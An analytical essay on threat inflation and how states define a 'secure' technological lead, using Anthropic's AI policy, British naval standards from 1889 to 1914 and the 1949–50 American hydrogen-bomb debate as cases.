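# Threat inflation and the shifting standard for a secure technological lead

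## What a secure lead is and what it means to inflate a threat

Threat inflation means creating more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis of the evidence available at the time would justify. Political scientists mostly apply the term to the arguments governments make before wars. It also matters when a state leads its rivals in a powerful technology and has to decide whether it is safe to hold back from building, testing or deploying something it could. Holding back usually shrinks the lead, so leaders often say they will do it only once they are safely ahead. The leader usually decides what "safely" means.

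Artificial intelligence offers a current example. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, calls for democracies to build a "safe, near-term lead". Anthropic argues that talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects while the American advantage is large. It warns that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 may be possible. Anthropic does not promise in this argument to slow down once that lead is reached, but it follows the familiar order of securing the lead first and cooperating on safety afterwards.

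Restraint can also depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes some commitments that apply only where the company can be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions. A developer could meet that condition without having a lead. A promise that depends on a lead instead requires someone to measure the lead and decide how much is enough.

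### Numbers, quality and time

A state can lead in numbers, by having more ships or chips than its rival, or in quality, by having better ones. It can also have lead time, which is how long the rival would need to reach the leader's present position. A state is often ahead on one measure and behind on another, as when its navy has fewer but better ships. Lead time can shrink even if the leader's position stays the same. A gap that a rival would close in twelve months at its present pace takes six if the pace doubles.

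The figures for AI diverge widely. Anthropic cites a study estimating that, if Washington tightened its export restrictions, America would have roughly 11 times as much compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) as China's AI sector. The same paper puts the best American models "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones. A month earlier, Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, had reported a much bleaker finding from a Stanford study. These figures measure different things, since compute is an input and the lead in months concerns what the finished models can do. But an official can still cite a respectable figure to argue either that the lead is comfortable or that it is nearly gone.

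### Four kinds of standard

Whatever measure it uses, the state also needs a standard, or bar, which is the size of the lead it says it must keep to be safe. This standard can take several forms.

A ratio standard sets the leader's required strength as a multiple of the strength of one or more rivals. Under a two-to-one standard, a leader whose rival has 20 ships needs 40, and must add two for every ship the rival adds. A fixed-margin standard requires the leader to stay a set amount ahead. With a margin of 20 ships, the leader also starts at 40 but needs only one new ship for each of the rival's. When the rival has 50 ships, the leader needs 100 under the ratio and 70 under the fixed margin. A leader with 90 ships would then fail the ratio test, even though its lead had grown from 20 ships to 40.

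Sufficiency, by contrast, means being able to do a fixed task, however many weapons the rival has. A government might decide that it needs enough missiles to destroy a certain list of targets even after absorbing an attack. Once it has them, a rival's extra missiles do not in themselves require it to build more. It may still need more if the rival can now destroy more of its force before it is used, and officials can always lengthen the list of targets. Sufficiency can therefore rise too, though somebody has to argue that the task has grown or become harder.

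The remaining standard is "as far ahead as possible". No state can meet it, because any state could have had a larger lead by spending more or taking fewer precautions. Restraint means declining to do something that would have extended the lead, so a state that holds back is less far ahead than it could be. The standard therefore rules out restraint whether the lead is three months or thirty years.

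Anthropic describes a lead of 12 to 24 months that the United States might secure. This resembles a fixed margin in time, but the company does not say at what point the lead would be enough. It also warns that calling the competition a race "can give the false impression that there is a finish line". If that is right, as it may well be, a leader would have to keep meeting its standard year after year, and could revise the standard each time.

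### The condition for restraint

A state never knows its lead exactly. It has an estimated lead, which is how far ahead it believes it is, and it has reason to subtract something because the rival may be stronger than he looks. That subtraction is the allowance for uncertainty. A secure lead is an estimated lead that still meets the required margin after the allowance. The condition for restraint is then:

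**estimated lead − allowance for uncertainty ≥ required margin**

This shorthand helps compare arguments that officials usually make in words, and the figures below are invented. Suppose a state believes it is seven months ahead, allows three months for what it may have missed, and wants a margin of three months. The allowance leaves a lead of four months, which is more than the margin, so the condition holds. The condition can fail in three ways.

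| Case (all figures in months) | Estimated lead | Allowance | Lead after allowance | Required margin | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Holds |
| Allowance grows | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Fails |
| Margin rises | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Fails |
| Estimate falls | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Fails |

The rival need not have done anything in any of the failing cases. Perhaps the state has lost a source of intelligence, a new government wants a larger margin, or analysts have changed how they count. There may also be a very good reason for the change, such as the discovery of a secret programme. The arithmetic cannot show which explanation is right, but it separates three disputes that people tend to confuse in public debate, where "we are not far enough ahead" can refer to any of them.

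Restraint also reduces the lead it depends on. If the leader in the starting position pauses for a month while the rival keeps advancing at the leader's usual pace, the estimated lead falls to six months. That leaves three months after the allowance, just enough to meet the condition. After a second month, the condition is no longer met. A state that wants to pause for half a year must therefore start about half a year above its stated margin.

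### How much to allow for what is unknown

The allowance leaves more room for judgement than the other two quantities. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes how American intelligence on the Soviet Union mixed "most likely" estimates with "worst case" ones. Which threat policy ought to address was a question for policymakers, but nobody posed it directly, and analysts sometimes answered it themselves by leaning toward the most plausible worst case. They thought this prudent because underestimating the threat could lead to defeat, while overestimating it would only lead to more military preparation than necessary. Lin (2012) finds that many analysts lean the same way because they believe they have a duty to tell policymakers how bad the harm could be, even though the worst case is rarely the most likely.

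The insurance argument is serious, because if the two errors really are that unequal, a state should accept many overestimates to avoid one underestimate. It is weaker if overestimates also do harm, and Garthoff identifies one harm that the analysts almost entirely overlooked. They treated Soviet forces and intentions as given, when these might have been partly a reaction to American policy. A leading state that arms against strength its rival does not have may give the rival a reason to acquire it. The leading state also loses whatever restraint would have achieved, which could be a lot if the technology is itself dangerous.

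Worst-case planning means sizing one's forces against the strongest rival thought possible. Under it, the leader also adds a larger safety margin the less it knows about a rival, so it can feel least secure where it knows least. A rival who hides everything looks formidable even if he is hiding weakness.

### Inflation and honest error

A generous allowance is not yet threat inflation, which Thrall and Cramer, in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define as an effort by elites to create concern that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify". Inflation need not involve lying. A Cato Institute chapter on the subject describes the common method of naming a danger and leaving out its probability. In its example, someone warns skiers on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire about avalanches by telling stories, which may all be true, of people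 buried in the Canadian Rockies. The chapter concedes that inflation can be hard to tell from prudent warning, "especially when the speaker's job is to warn".

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offers a more usable test. He gives four marks, any one of which separates inflation from what he calls "ordinary conservatism":

- claims outside the range that disinterested experts would find plausible;
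- a consistent run of worst-case claims on matters that have little logical connection;
- a double standard for evidence, which favours the alarming reading;
- circular argument, as when a rival's hostility proves that he has the weapons and the weapons prove his hostility.

A threat assessment that assumes several unrelated worst cases is suspect because they are unlikely to all be true. Suppose a rival has a one in ten chance of being much stronger than it looks in each of three unrelated respects. The chance that it is much stronger in all three is one in a thousand. An analyst could reasonably mention each possibility but would almost certainly be wrong to assert all three together.

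Kaufmann's marks all concern reasoning and evidence, so an observer can apply them without knowing how things turned out. The same test separates inflation from honest error. If the evidence pointed to a large rival force, analysts who reported one made an honest mistake, even if the force never appeared. An official who went well beyond the evidence inflated the threat, even if later events bore him out. Hindsight obscures this distinction because it makes every overestimate look suspect. Even in the best-known example of inflation, the missile gap (a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles), the later discovery that no such lead existed does not settle who exaggerated and who was merely wrong.

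People who accept the definition of threat inflation can still disagree about whether a case meets it. In a review of Thrall and Cramer's book, Kreps contrasts two contributors' views of the claims made about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. Kaufmann holds that officials chose intelligence for its political usefulness. The political scientist Robert Jervis replies that almost everyone read the scattered and ambiguous evidence the same way, and that Iraq's past conduct made this reading plausible. If Jervis is right, much of the affair was closer to honest error. But Kaufmann argued in a 2004 article that the information needed to refute nearly all the claims was available before the war, both inside and outside the government. They disagree about what a fair-minded analyst could have known at the time. Why officials inflate threats is a separate question, on which scholars offer several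 competing theories.

Threat inflation can make the estimated lead too small or the allowance too large. A government can also put off restraint without exaggerating anything, by raising the margin it requires. For example, it could describe its rival accurately but decide that it now wants a margin of five months instead of three. The larger margin might be wise or foolish, but someone who checked only the intelligence would miss the change.

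### The National Intelligence Estimate

Judging what the evidence supported at the time requires a record of what analysts then believed. For American cases, the most important record is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question of national security. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Intelligence Estimates* describes how an NIE is produced. One or more analysts write a draft, senior officials from all the agencies review it, and the agency heads consider the result before it goes to the president. The Director of National Intelligence now presides. During the Cold War, the Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA, had that role.

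An "agreed" estimate did not require unanimity. Kent (1976), in *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate*, drew on his 17 years in the office that drafted the estimates, and he insisted that each one belonged to the Director. The other intelligence chiefs could argue with the Director but not outvote him, and he could not make them concur. A chief who disagreed could dissent in a footnote giving his office's name and its alternative view. Normally his representative had already signalled the objection while the agencies were reviewing the draft. The footnote could run to almost any length and contain almost anything, although custom discouraged "I told you so" and attacks on the sanity of the majority. General Walter Bedell Smith, who created the series, once said he would be willing to publish an estimate even if every member of his advisory committee dissented from it.

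These footnotes show what officials with much the same secret evidence could believe at the same time, which is about as close as the record comes to Kaufmann's range of plausible opinion. But those officials had interests of their own. Kent mentions "self-serving footnotes", and the Congressional Research Service notes that agency perspectives can shape an estimate when the judgement could affect the size of America's own forces. A dissent that later proved correct is therefore weak evidence by itself that the main text inflated the threat.

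NIEs deal with foreign developments and, as the Congressional Research Service points out, "are not net assessments", meaning that they do not directly compare American forces with foreign ones. An NIE can estimate a rival's forces and indicate how uncertain the estimate is. Someone else has to estimate the lead from that, and policymakers decide how large the lead must be.

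## Britain's changing standard of naval superiority, 1859–1914

Before 1914 British ministers publicly estimated the country's naval lead, and from 1889 they also told Parliament how large it had to be. Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, contains both sets of figures. A reader can often use them to tell whether a demand for more ships arose because a rival had grown stronger or because the standard had risen.

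During the earlier alarms, Britain had no agreed standard for how large its naval lead should be. In *The three panics* (1862), Richard Cobden, a Member of Parliament and free-trade campaigner, described scares about France in 1847–48, 1851–53 and 1859–61. He compared the two fleets and argued that Britain had taken fright at a weaker navy. The third panic came as both countries turned to ironclads, warships protected by metal armour. France launched the *Gloire* in 1859, and Britain launched the larger *Warrior* a year later. The Spectator, reviewing the pamphlet in April 1862, accepted that all three panics were unfounded and that France's rulers had not intended to attack, but still called the argument "entirely beside the mark". A country that depends on its fleet may want a margin even over a neighbour that means no harm.

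### The two-power standard

Hansard's *Naval Defence* records that the government asked for £21.5 million for new ships under the Naval Defence Act of 1889. In return, Lord George Hamilton, First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister in charge of the navy), promised in Hansard's *British and Foreign Navies* that by 1894 the fleet would equal any two foreign navies combined. This ratio became known as the two-power standard. Hamilton could call for a larger fleet without believing that the navy was weak. A critic quoted in Hansard reminded him that in 1887 he had boasted of assembling the most powerful fleet ever seen in peacetime.

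By December 1893 Hamilton was in opposition and thought that Britain had roughly reached its target. But Hansard records him telling the Commons that command of the sea was in jeopardy because of the ships under construction. France and Russia would soon be building 28 large vessels, 17 of them battleships, while Britain would be building four, three of them battleships. A big ship took about three years to finish, so this construction would affect the balance in 1896. The Chancellor of the Exchequer had said earlier that British superiority had never been so great. Both men could be right, since the Chancellor was describing the present fleet and Hamilton a future one.

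Hamilton also called equality with the next two strongest European navies the "minimum standard of security". In 1889 equality had been the goal of a five-year programme. Treating it as a minimum raised the standard slightly, because it invited demands for more than equality.

In November 1908 the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, accepted that the standard meant 10 per cent more capital ships (the largest warships) than the next two powers combined (Hansard, 1908). If those powers had 20 ships each, Britain now needed 44 instead of 40. Earlier that year Asquith had spoken of commanding the sea against "any reasonably possible combination of Powers", and he insisted that the two definitions were for the moment identical (Hansard, 1908). They could easily differ, because the earlier wording let a government leave out a friendly navy, such as that of the United States, while the 10 per cent rule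 counted the next two navies even if they were friendly.

### The scare of 1909

By then the British battleship HMS *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, had made the number of battleships a less reliable measure of naval strength. Its main guns were all heavy, and its turbines made it faster than earlier battleships. Britain still had 40 first-class battleships of the older kind to Germany's 20, according to Hansard's *Pre Dreadnought Battleships*, but both countries started from almost nothing in the new class, which took the ship's name.

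In Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*, Reginald McKenna, First Lord from 1908, said that over three years Britain had laid down eight large armoured ships and Germany eleven. He described Britain's restraint as a deliberate attempt to lead the world in restricting armaments, which British superiority had made possible. The Liberal government also wanted to save money. Still, Britain held back while it felt safe, and Germany did not follow its example.

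The reports that ended this policy began in October 1908. Matthew Seligmann reconstructs them from Admiralty papers in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*. A Berlin newspaper reported that two battleships of the 1909 programme already had builders, although the contracts were not due until April. The British naval attaché in Berlin, Captain Herbert Heath, confirmed the story and added in November that work on the materials had begun. The Admiralty turned for corroboration to Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer and now a senior manager at the arms firm Vickers. When the Schichau yard at Danzig refused to let him in, Dawson walked out on the ice in front of it and saw that work had started on the keel of a large battleship, weeks before the order was due.

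Early orders alarmed the Admiralty because it already had a high opinion of German industry. Heavy guns and their mountings took longer to make than hulls, and Krupp, which supplied most of the German navy's guns, was expanding fast. In July 1908 the director of naval intelligence concluded that Germany would soon be able to lay down eight or nine battleships a year. The Admiralty had recently put the British maximum at six. Its forecasts for the spring of 1912 depended on how Germany used this capacity:

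| Assumption | German dreadnoughts, spring 1912 |
|---|---|
| Germany keeps to its published timetable | 13 |
| Germany starts and finishes its 1909 ships early | 17 |
| Germany does the same with the next year's ships | 21 |
| Actual number | 10 |

Britain could count on 16 dreadnoughts, including four that it planned to start in 1909. On 16 March McKenna asked Parliament for those four and for power to order four more. He admitted, in a passage later quoted in Hansard (1910), that the government no longer knew how fast Germany was building. According to The Spectator (1909), Arthur Balfour, leader of the Unionist opposition, calculated that Germany might have 13 dreadnoughts to Britain's ten by December 1910. Unionists used the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait" to demand all eight ships at once.

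On 29 March the opposition moved a vote of censure. Hansard's *Vote of Censure* records that Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, replied with information from Berlin that Germany did not intend to have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912, and that the two ships it had promised to builders early would not enter service before that October. Grey accepted this in good faith but pointed out that Germany could change its mind. He announced an allowance for uncertainty as government policy, saying that positive information would justify rapid building but that "lack of information may also be a reason for proceeding".

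In July McKenna confirmed the four extra ships, now also citing programmes of four large ships each in Italy and Austria. These programmes were real, but ministers had given a different reason in March. In Hansard (1911) the MP Robert Harcourt pointed out that Asquith had justified the extra ships solely by the possibility of 17 German dreadnoughts. He asked why Britain was still completing 20 ships instead of 16 if the government had accepted the lower German figure. McKenna put off his answer to a later debate.

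### Reasonable fear or convenient alarm?

The Admiralty had not invented the early orders. At the end of March 1909 Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval ministry, admitted to the German parliament that he had promised two contracts months early. Seligmann also shows that British naval leaders repeated their fears in private. One of the Sea Lords, the admirals on the Admiralty's board, gave the figures 17 and 21 in a letter to a fellow officer. McKenna, who had come to the Admiralty to restrain spending, risked his career by demanding eight battleships.

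The Admiralty's error was to assume that ships begun early would be finished early. Late deliveries of armour plate, hasty design changes and cumbersome inspections slowed German yards, which took 36 to 40 months to complete a large ship. British officers had seen Krupp's new workshops but knew little about these delays. Neither of the two ships entered service early. Seligmann thinks the mistake understandable and the navy's leaders probably prudent, though he finds that they consistently put the worst interpretation on news from Germany. Admiral Fisher, the professional head of the navy, explained to a royal secretary that "we must have a large margin against lying!"

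Philip Dumas, Heath's predecessor in Berlin, recalled telling Fisher in August 1908, before the scare began, that German yards were starting ships early to avoid dismissing workers during a slump. Dumas's surviving accounts date from 1909 and later, but Fisher gave much the same reason in a letter to McKenna in August 1908. Tirpitz later offered a similar account, adding that early contracts had secured a better price. The forecasts of 17 and 21 made sense only if Germany was doing something more ambitious. As an upper limit, 17 was a fair warning in March 1909, when the government had just discovered that Tirpitz's earlier denials were false, but by July it was a weaker reason to build four battleships.

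David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, opposed the large programme in cabinet and dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip". Some did come from contractors. H. H. Mulliner, manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, had been warning the government about Krupp since 1906, and his firm stood to gain from any increase in British orders. An officer wrote on one of Mulliner's letters that confirmation from "an unprejudiced source" was desirable. Seligmann gives Mulliner little weight because the Admiralty already knew about the expansion from its own people. But Dawson, whose naval past may have made him more trustworthy, also worked for an arms firm, Vickers, which had an interest in selling battleships.

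Party politics also pushed the numbers up. Arthur Lee, who moved the vote of censure, wanted Britain to keep a "crushing superiority" over Germany. He complained that British armour-plate makers could produce 45,000 tons a year but had received orders for less than 15,000 tons in two years, which was an argument for more orders whatever Germany did. Grey accused the opposition of presenting "the maximum of improbability", while Lee blamed Asquith for starting the alarm. The historian Nicholas Lambert, whose view Seligmann disputes, holds that the Admiralty of these years exploited public fear of Germany to improve its budget. Party and commercial interests help explain why the demand for eight ships was so hard to resist, but they explain much less about the attaché's reports, which arrived months before the public campaign.

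### Sixty per cent over Germany

During 1909 Asquith also changed the two-power standard. In Hansard's *Navy Two Power Standard*, McKenna repeated the new wording, which compared Britain's "total effective strength for defensive purposes" with the strength of two other fleets "for aggressive purposes". This lowered the standard, or at least made it less clear, because it removed the 10 per cent margin and allowed ministers to discount ships that a distant power could not easily send to attack Britain. When an MP objected that Germany and the United States together had 45 older battleships to Britain's 40, McKenna told him to study the words again. Two years later, in Hansard (1911), McKenna confirmed that the government still used this definition and not the 1908 one.

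In March 1912 Winston Churchill, who had opposed the eight ships in 1909 but was now First Lord, replaced the two-power standard. He argued in Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1912-13* that it had been sensible when the next two navies belonged to France and Russia, which were also Britain's most likely enemies, but that the danger now came from Germany alone. Britain would therefore keep 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany, as Churchill said it had in practice been doing for some years.

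The 1912 rule was easier to meet than the 1908 rule only if the second navy counted under the 1908 rule was large enough. If Germany has ten ships and the next rival has five, the 1908 rule requires 16.5 British ships and the 1912 rule requires 16. If the next rival has only four, the 1908 rule requires 15.4, so the 1912 rule is harder to meet. Churchill thought a two-power standard confined to Europe would be "wholly inadequate", and that including the United States had made the rule no longer sensible. On his account, he was asking for more than a European two-power standard would have required, though he was probably asking for less than the 1908 rule would have required with a large American fleet in the count.

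Germany actually had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912, so the new 60 per cent margin required 16 British ships. Britain would have had that many without the four extra ships, although nobody could have known this during the scare of 1909.

Churchill said Britain could accept so "moderate" a standard as 60 percent only because it had many good older battleships, and that the ratio would have to rise as they aged. He also promised two British ships for every one that Germany added to its programme, so Britain would build 21 ships over the next six years if Germany built 12, and 25 if Germany built 14. Later in 1912 the government adopted a separate standard for the Mediterranean, which the International Churchill Society (2015) describes as a fleet equal to that of any single power there except France.

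The same calculation also allowed for reductions. Churchill offered to cancel British ships whenever Germany cancelled its own, and he proposed a "holiday" in 1913, in which Germany would drop three ships and Britain five. Neither side would have needed a treaty, and Britain would have kept its lead. Germany instead enlarged its programme in June 1912, and Churchill reported in Hansard (1914) that there had been no German slowdown for Britain to match. He had told the Commons in Hansard (1913) that Britain would have its 60 per cent margin in completed dreadnoughts by the end of March 1913. Britain did not pause on reaching that margin, because Churchill had tied reductions to German building and not to the size of Britain's lead.

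## The American atomic monopoly and the hydrogen bomb, 1945–1950

From 1945 until August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its lead would have met any ratio standard, because its rivals had none. Yet no American government declared this lead large enough to stop making bombs. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, it would give up its bombs only after a system of international control was working. The Soviet Union would not accept the plan.

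The Americans were in less of a hurry to build the next weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "Super", which would use an atomic bomb to ignite a far larger explosion in a form of hydrogen. According to Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), scientists had studied the theory for seven years without giving it high priority. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, recalled that under the official programme, a Super was expected by about 1958. So the atomic monopoly did allow a slow pace, but nobody had promised to keep to it, and the work sped up once the monopoly ended.

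### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

In 1945 most American atomic scientists thought the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb. Intelligence analysts later expected it to take longer. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts of the CIA's analytical branch, the Office of Reports and Estimates. Burr (2009) adds another forecast that the office produced after the Soviet test.

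| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | None given | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test, so the scientists had been right. The 1948 forecast had put the most probable date almost four years too late and the earliest date about ten months too late. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) lists the intelligence agencies of the State Department, the army and the air force as agreeing with the forecast, along with the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian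 agency that ran the American nuclear programme. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee forecast a bomb by January 1951, which was closer but still more than a year late.

The analysts' main mistake was to rely on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore for a large programme. Steury describes evidence that should have made them doubt this. From December 1946 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making exceptionally pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, when the entire United States made three to five tons a year. Each month's shipment was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union lacked the ore for such a programme, and kept their estimate.

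They also used the American wartime project as a timetable. But Soviet scientists knew from the start that a bomb could work, and they had help from captured German specialists and from spies. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a summary of a history of the hydrogen bomb, describes a recruit to the Soviet atomic espionage department who found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

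In June 1947 the analysts had called January 1950 the "absolute lower limit" for a first Soviet bomb, assuming that the Soviet Union would at worst match the American pace. The Soviet Union moved faster than that, so the analysts had allowed too little for uncertainty, whereas British admirals had allowed generously for it in 1909.

CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told Congress in October that the error was only "a few months", which was roughly true of the earliest forecast date. McMahon then read out the forecast of mid-1953. That same month air force intelligence estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. American analysts had gone from underestimating Soviet atomic strength to overestimating it in about six weeks. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951.

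### The scientists' case for holding back

The Soviet test led the Atomic Energy Commission to ask its scientific advisers whether it should begin an all-out effort to build the Super. Their chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949, and none would endorse the effort.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) objected to the Super because there was no limit to how powerful such a bomb could be, and using one would mean killing civilians on a vast scale. It thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. The committee was not arguing for disarmament. It recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and urgent studies of how to make more bomb material, and it supported the "booster", which would use a little fusion fuel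 to make an atomic bomb more efficient.

The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex stating that a Super "should never be produced". They wanted an unconditional American commitment, which they hoped would set an example. At his 1954 security clearance hearing, Oppenheimer testified that the committee had never meant its opposition to be permanent. But he conceded, in testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, that the annex had opposed the whole programme and not just a crash effort.

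The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wrote the minority annex. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought American instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

Both annexes also considered what would happen if the Soviet Union went ahead with the hydrogen bomb. The majority wrote that "reprisals by our large stock of atomic bombs would be comparably effective", and Fermi and Rabi also thought the stockpile adequate for military retaliation. This was a standard of sufficiency, by which the United States needed to be able to devastate the Soviet Union in reply to an attack, whether or not it had the largest bomb. The committee believed the existing stockpile already met that standard.

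The numbers gave this argument some support. Moscow covered about 120 square miles and Leningrad 110, and few other Soviet targets were large enough to need a Super. By McMahon's own figures, an atomic bomb destroyed about seven square miles, so 17 or 18 could do to Moscow what one Super would. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to President Truman, shows that all five commissioners agreed that by 1956 Supers might not let America destroy a much larger area in retaliation than additional atomic bombs would. They still split three to two against development. Henry Smyth, a physicist in the majority, added that a decision to refrain would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

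Many of the people debating the stockpile did not know its size. The New York Review of Books notes that George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, never knew how many atomic bombs his country had, and never asked. An official without that number could not tell whether the stockpile was sufficient, even with a sensible standard.

The United States had been bad at predicting the Soviet bomb but quick to detect it. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test, and Truman announced the test within three weeks. The committee's proposal depended more on detection than on prediction, because Washington would learn from a detected test that its restraint had failed. McMahon doubted that instruments could identify a fusion explosion from far away. He also asked what good the warning would do if the United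 States was by then too far behind to catch up.

### The case for going ahead

McMahon made the fullest case for the Super in a letter to Truman in November. He accused the scientists of inconsistency for claiming that the bomb would add nothing to the existing arsenal while singling it out as uniquely terrible. The scientists could answer that a weapon can kill far more civilians without deterring an enemy much better. McMahon's stronger objection was that an attacker who used a few Supers on the largest industrial areas could save hundreds of atomic bombs for the victim's air and naval bases. The victim might then be unable to hit back, a possibility that neither annex addressed.

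He also pointed out that some of the Super's opponents had correctly predicted an early Soviet atomic bomb, yet now thought a Soviet Super might be a decade away. He argued that nobody should be complacent when American and British intelligence had just missed the first Soviet bomb "by three years". That error was a good reason to allow for more uncertainty, but it did not show that the Soviet Union was close to a Super.

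Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners who favoured development, proposed a different standard. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) he argued that the United States "must be as completely armed as any possible enemy" and should not renounce any weapon that an enemy might reasonably be expected to have. He was asking for parity in each kind of weapon, so a large lead in atomic bombs could not make up for the lack of a hydrogen bomb. As a precedent he mentioned a naval ratio of 5:3:3, presumably meaning the 5:5:3 ratio for American, British and Japanese capital ships in the Washington treaty of 1922. It was an odd choice, because the United States had accepted a limit on its own fleet in that treaty in return for limits on the others.

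Later in the same memorandum, Strauss went beyond parity and wrote that until all countries disarmed, America needed "the most potent weapons that our technology can devise". This comes close to the standard of being as far ahead as possible, regardless of the rival's strength. Strauss still feared that a Soviet project begun some years earlier might be nearly finished, because he thought a Super might take only about two years to develop.

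The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed services, told the secretary of defence on 23 November that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, if the United States did not. They considered it imperative to find out whether the bomb was feasible, and argued that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building one. The physicist Edward Teller, who had pressed for the bomb for years, had held a similar view since 1945, when he wrote to Enrico Fermi that if such a bomb was possible, the United States could only delay its development. He added that control would be more stable if governments understood the full problem.

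The committee's majority wrote that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, but it did not claim that American restraint would stop the Soviet Union either. It was ready to accept the risk that the Soviet Union would go ahead. The two sides differed mainly over what America would need if that happened. The scientists thought the ability to retaliate would be enough, while Strauss and the Joint Chiefs wanted the same weapon.

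### Truman's decision

In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (31 January 1950), Truman announced that the Atomic Energy Commission would continue work on "all forms of atomic weapons, including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb", and promised to go on until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Like the Baruch Plan, this policy made restraint depend on an agreement rather than on the size of the American lead.

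The order sounded limited. In a letter to the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, Truman (1950) asked him to determine whether the weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Department of Defense. But the scientists had already warned that the only way to find out whether a Super would work was to build one and set it off. Acting Secretary of Defense William Foster later recalled in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that the letter also called for work on the means of delivering the weapon.

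The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the strategy review that Truman ordered on the same day, quotes his advisers as having asked whether a programme to determine feasibility would prejudge "the more fundamental decisions". In practice it did, and Truman secretly approved an all-out effort in March, before the council had finished the review.

### Would waiting have been safe?

York returned to the decision in his 1975 article and in a book, *The Advisors*. He had been the first director of Livermore, a laboratory founded in 1952 to speed up work on hydrogen bombs. He asked how much danger the United States would have faced if it had followed the advice of Oppenheimer's committee and the Soviet Union had gone ahead with the hydrogen bomb anyway.

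York started from what actually happened. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a way for a small atomic explosion to ignite a fusion explosion of almost unlimited size. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition, largely because he thought a Soviet version was inevitable. The first American test of the design, Mike, released the energy of ten million tons of TNT (ten megatons) in November 1952. That month the United States also tested King, an ordinary atomic bomb of half a megaton. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 used some fusion fuel, but York judged it no larger than King and did not count it as a superbomb. The Soviet Union tested its first superbomb in November 1955.

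York then constructed two alternatives. In both, the Soviet test of August 1953 still takes place and shocks the United States into a crash programme. If that programme had taken as long as the real one, the Americans would have tested a superbomb in about April 1956. York thought they might have done so by September 1955, because they would have had better computers and the results of the booster tests.

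| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| Worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In York's most probable alternative, the Soviet superbomb comes later than it did, because there is no Mike test to show Soviet scientists that a much better design exists. The United States keeps a lead of nine months to three years. In his worst plausible alternative, the Soviet superbomb is not delayed, and the United States finishes between two months ahead and five months behind. York did not think a few months would matter, because it usually took several years to get from a first test to a large number of weapons, and the United States could produce more of them. He concluded that the common belief that waiting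 would have led to disaster was "almost surely wrong".

York thought there was also a chance, though much less than even, that waiting would have prevented the weapon or delayed it for years. This depended on the design remaining undiscovered until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control, were in power. Both their governments suspended nuclear tests in 1958. York thought the possible benefit justified a small risk.

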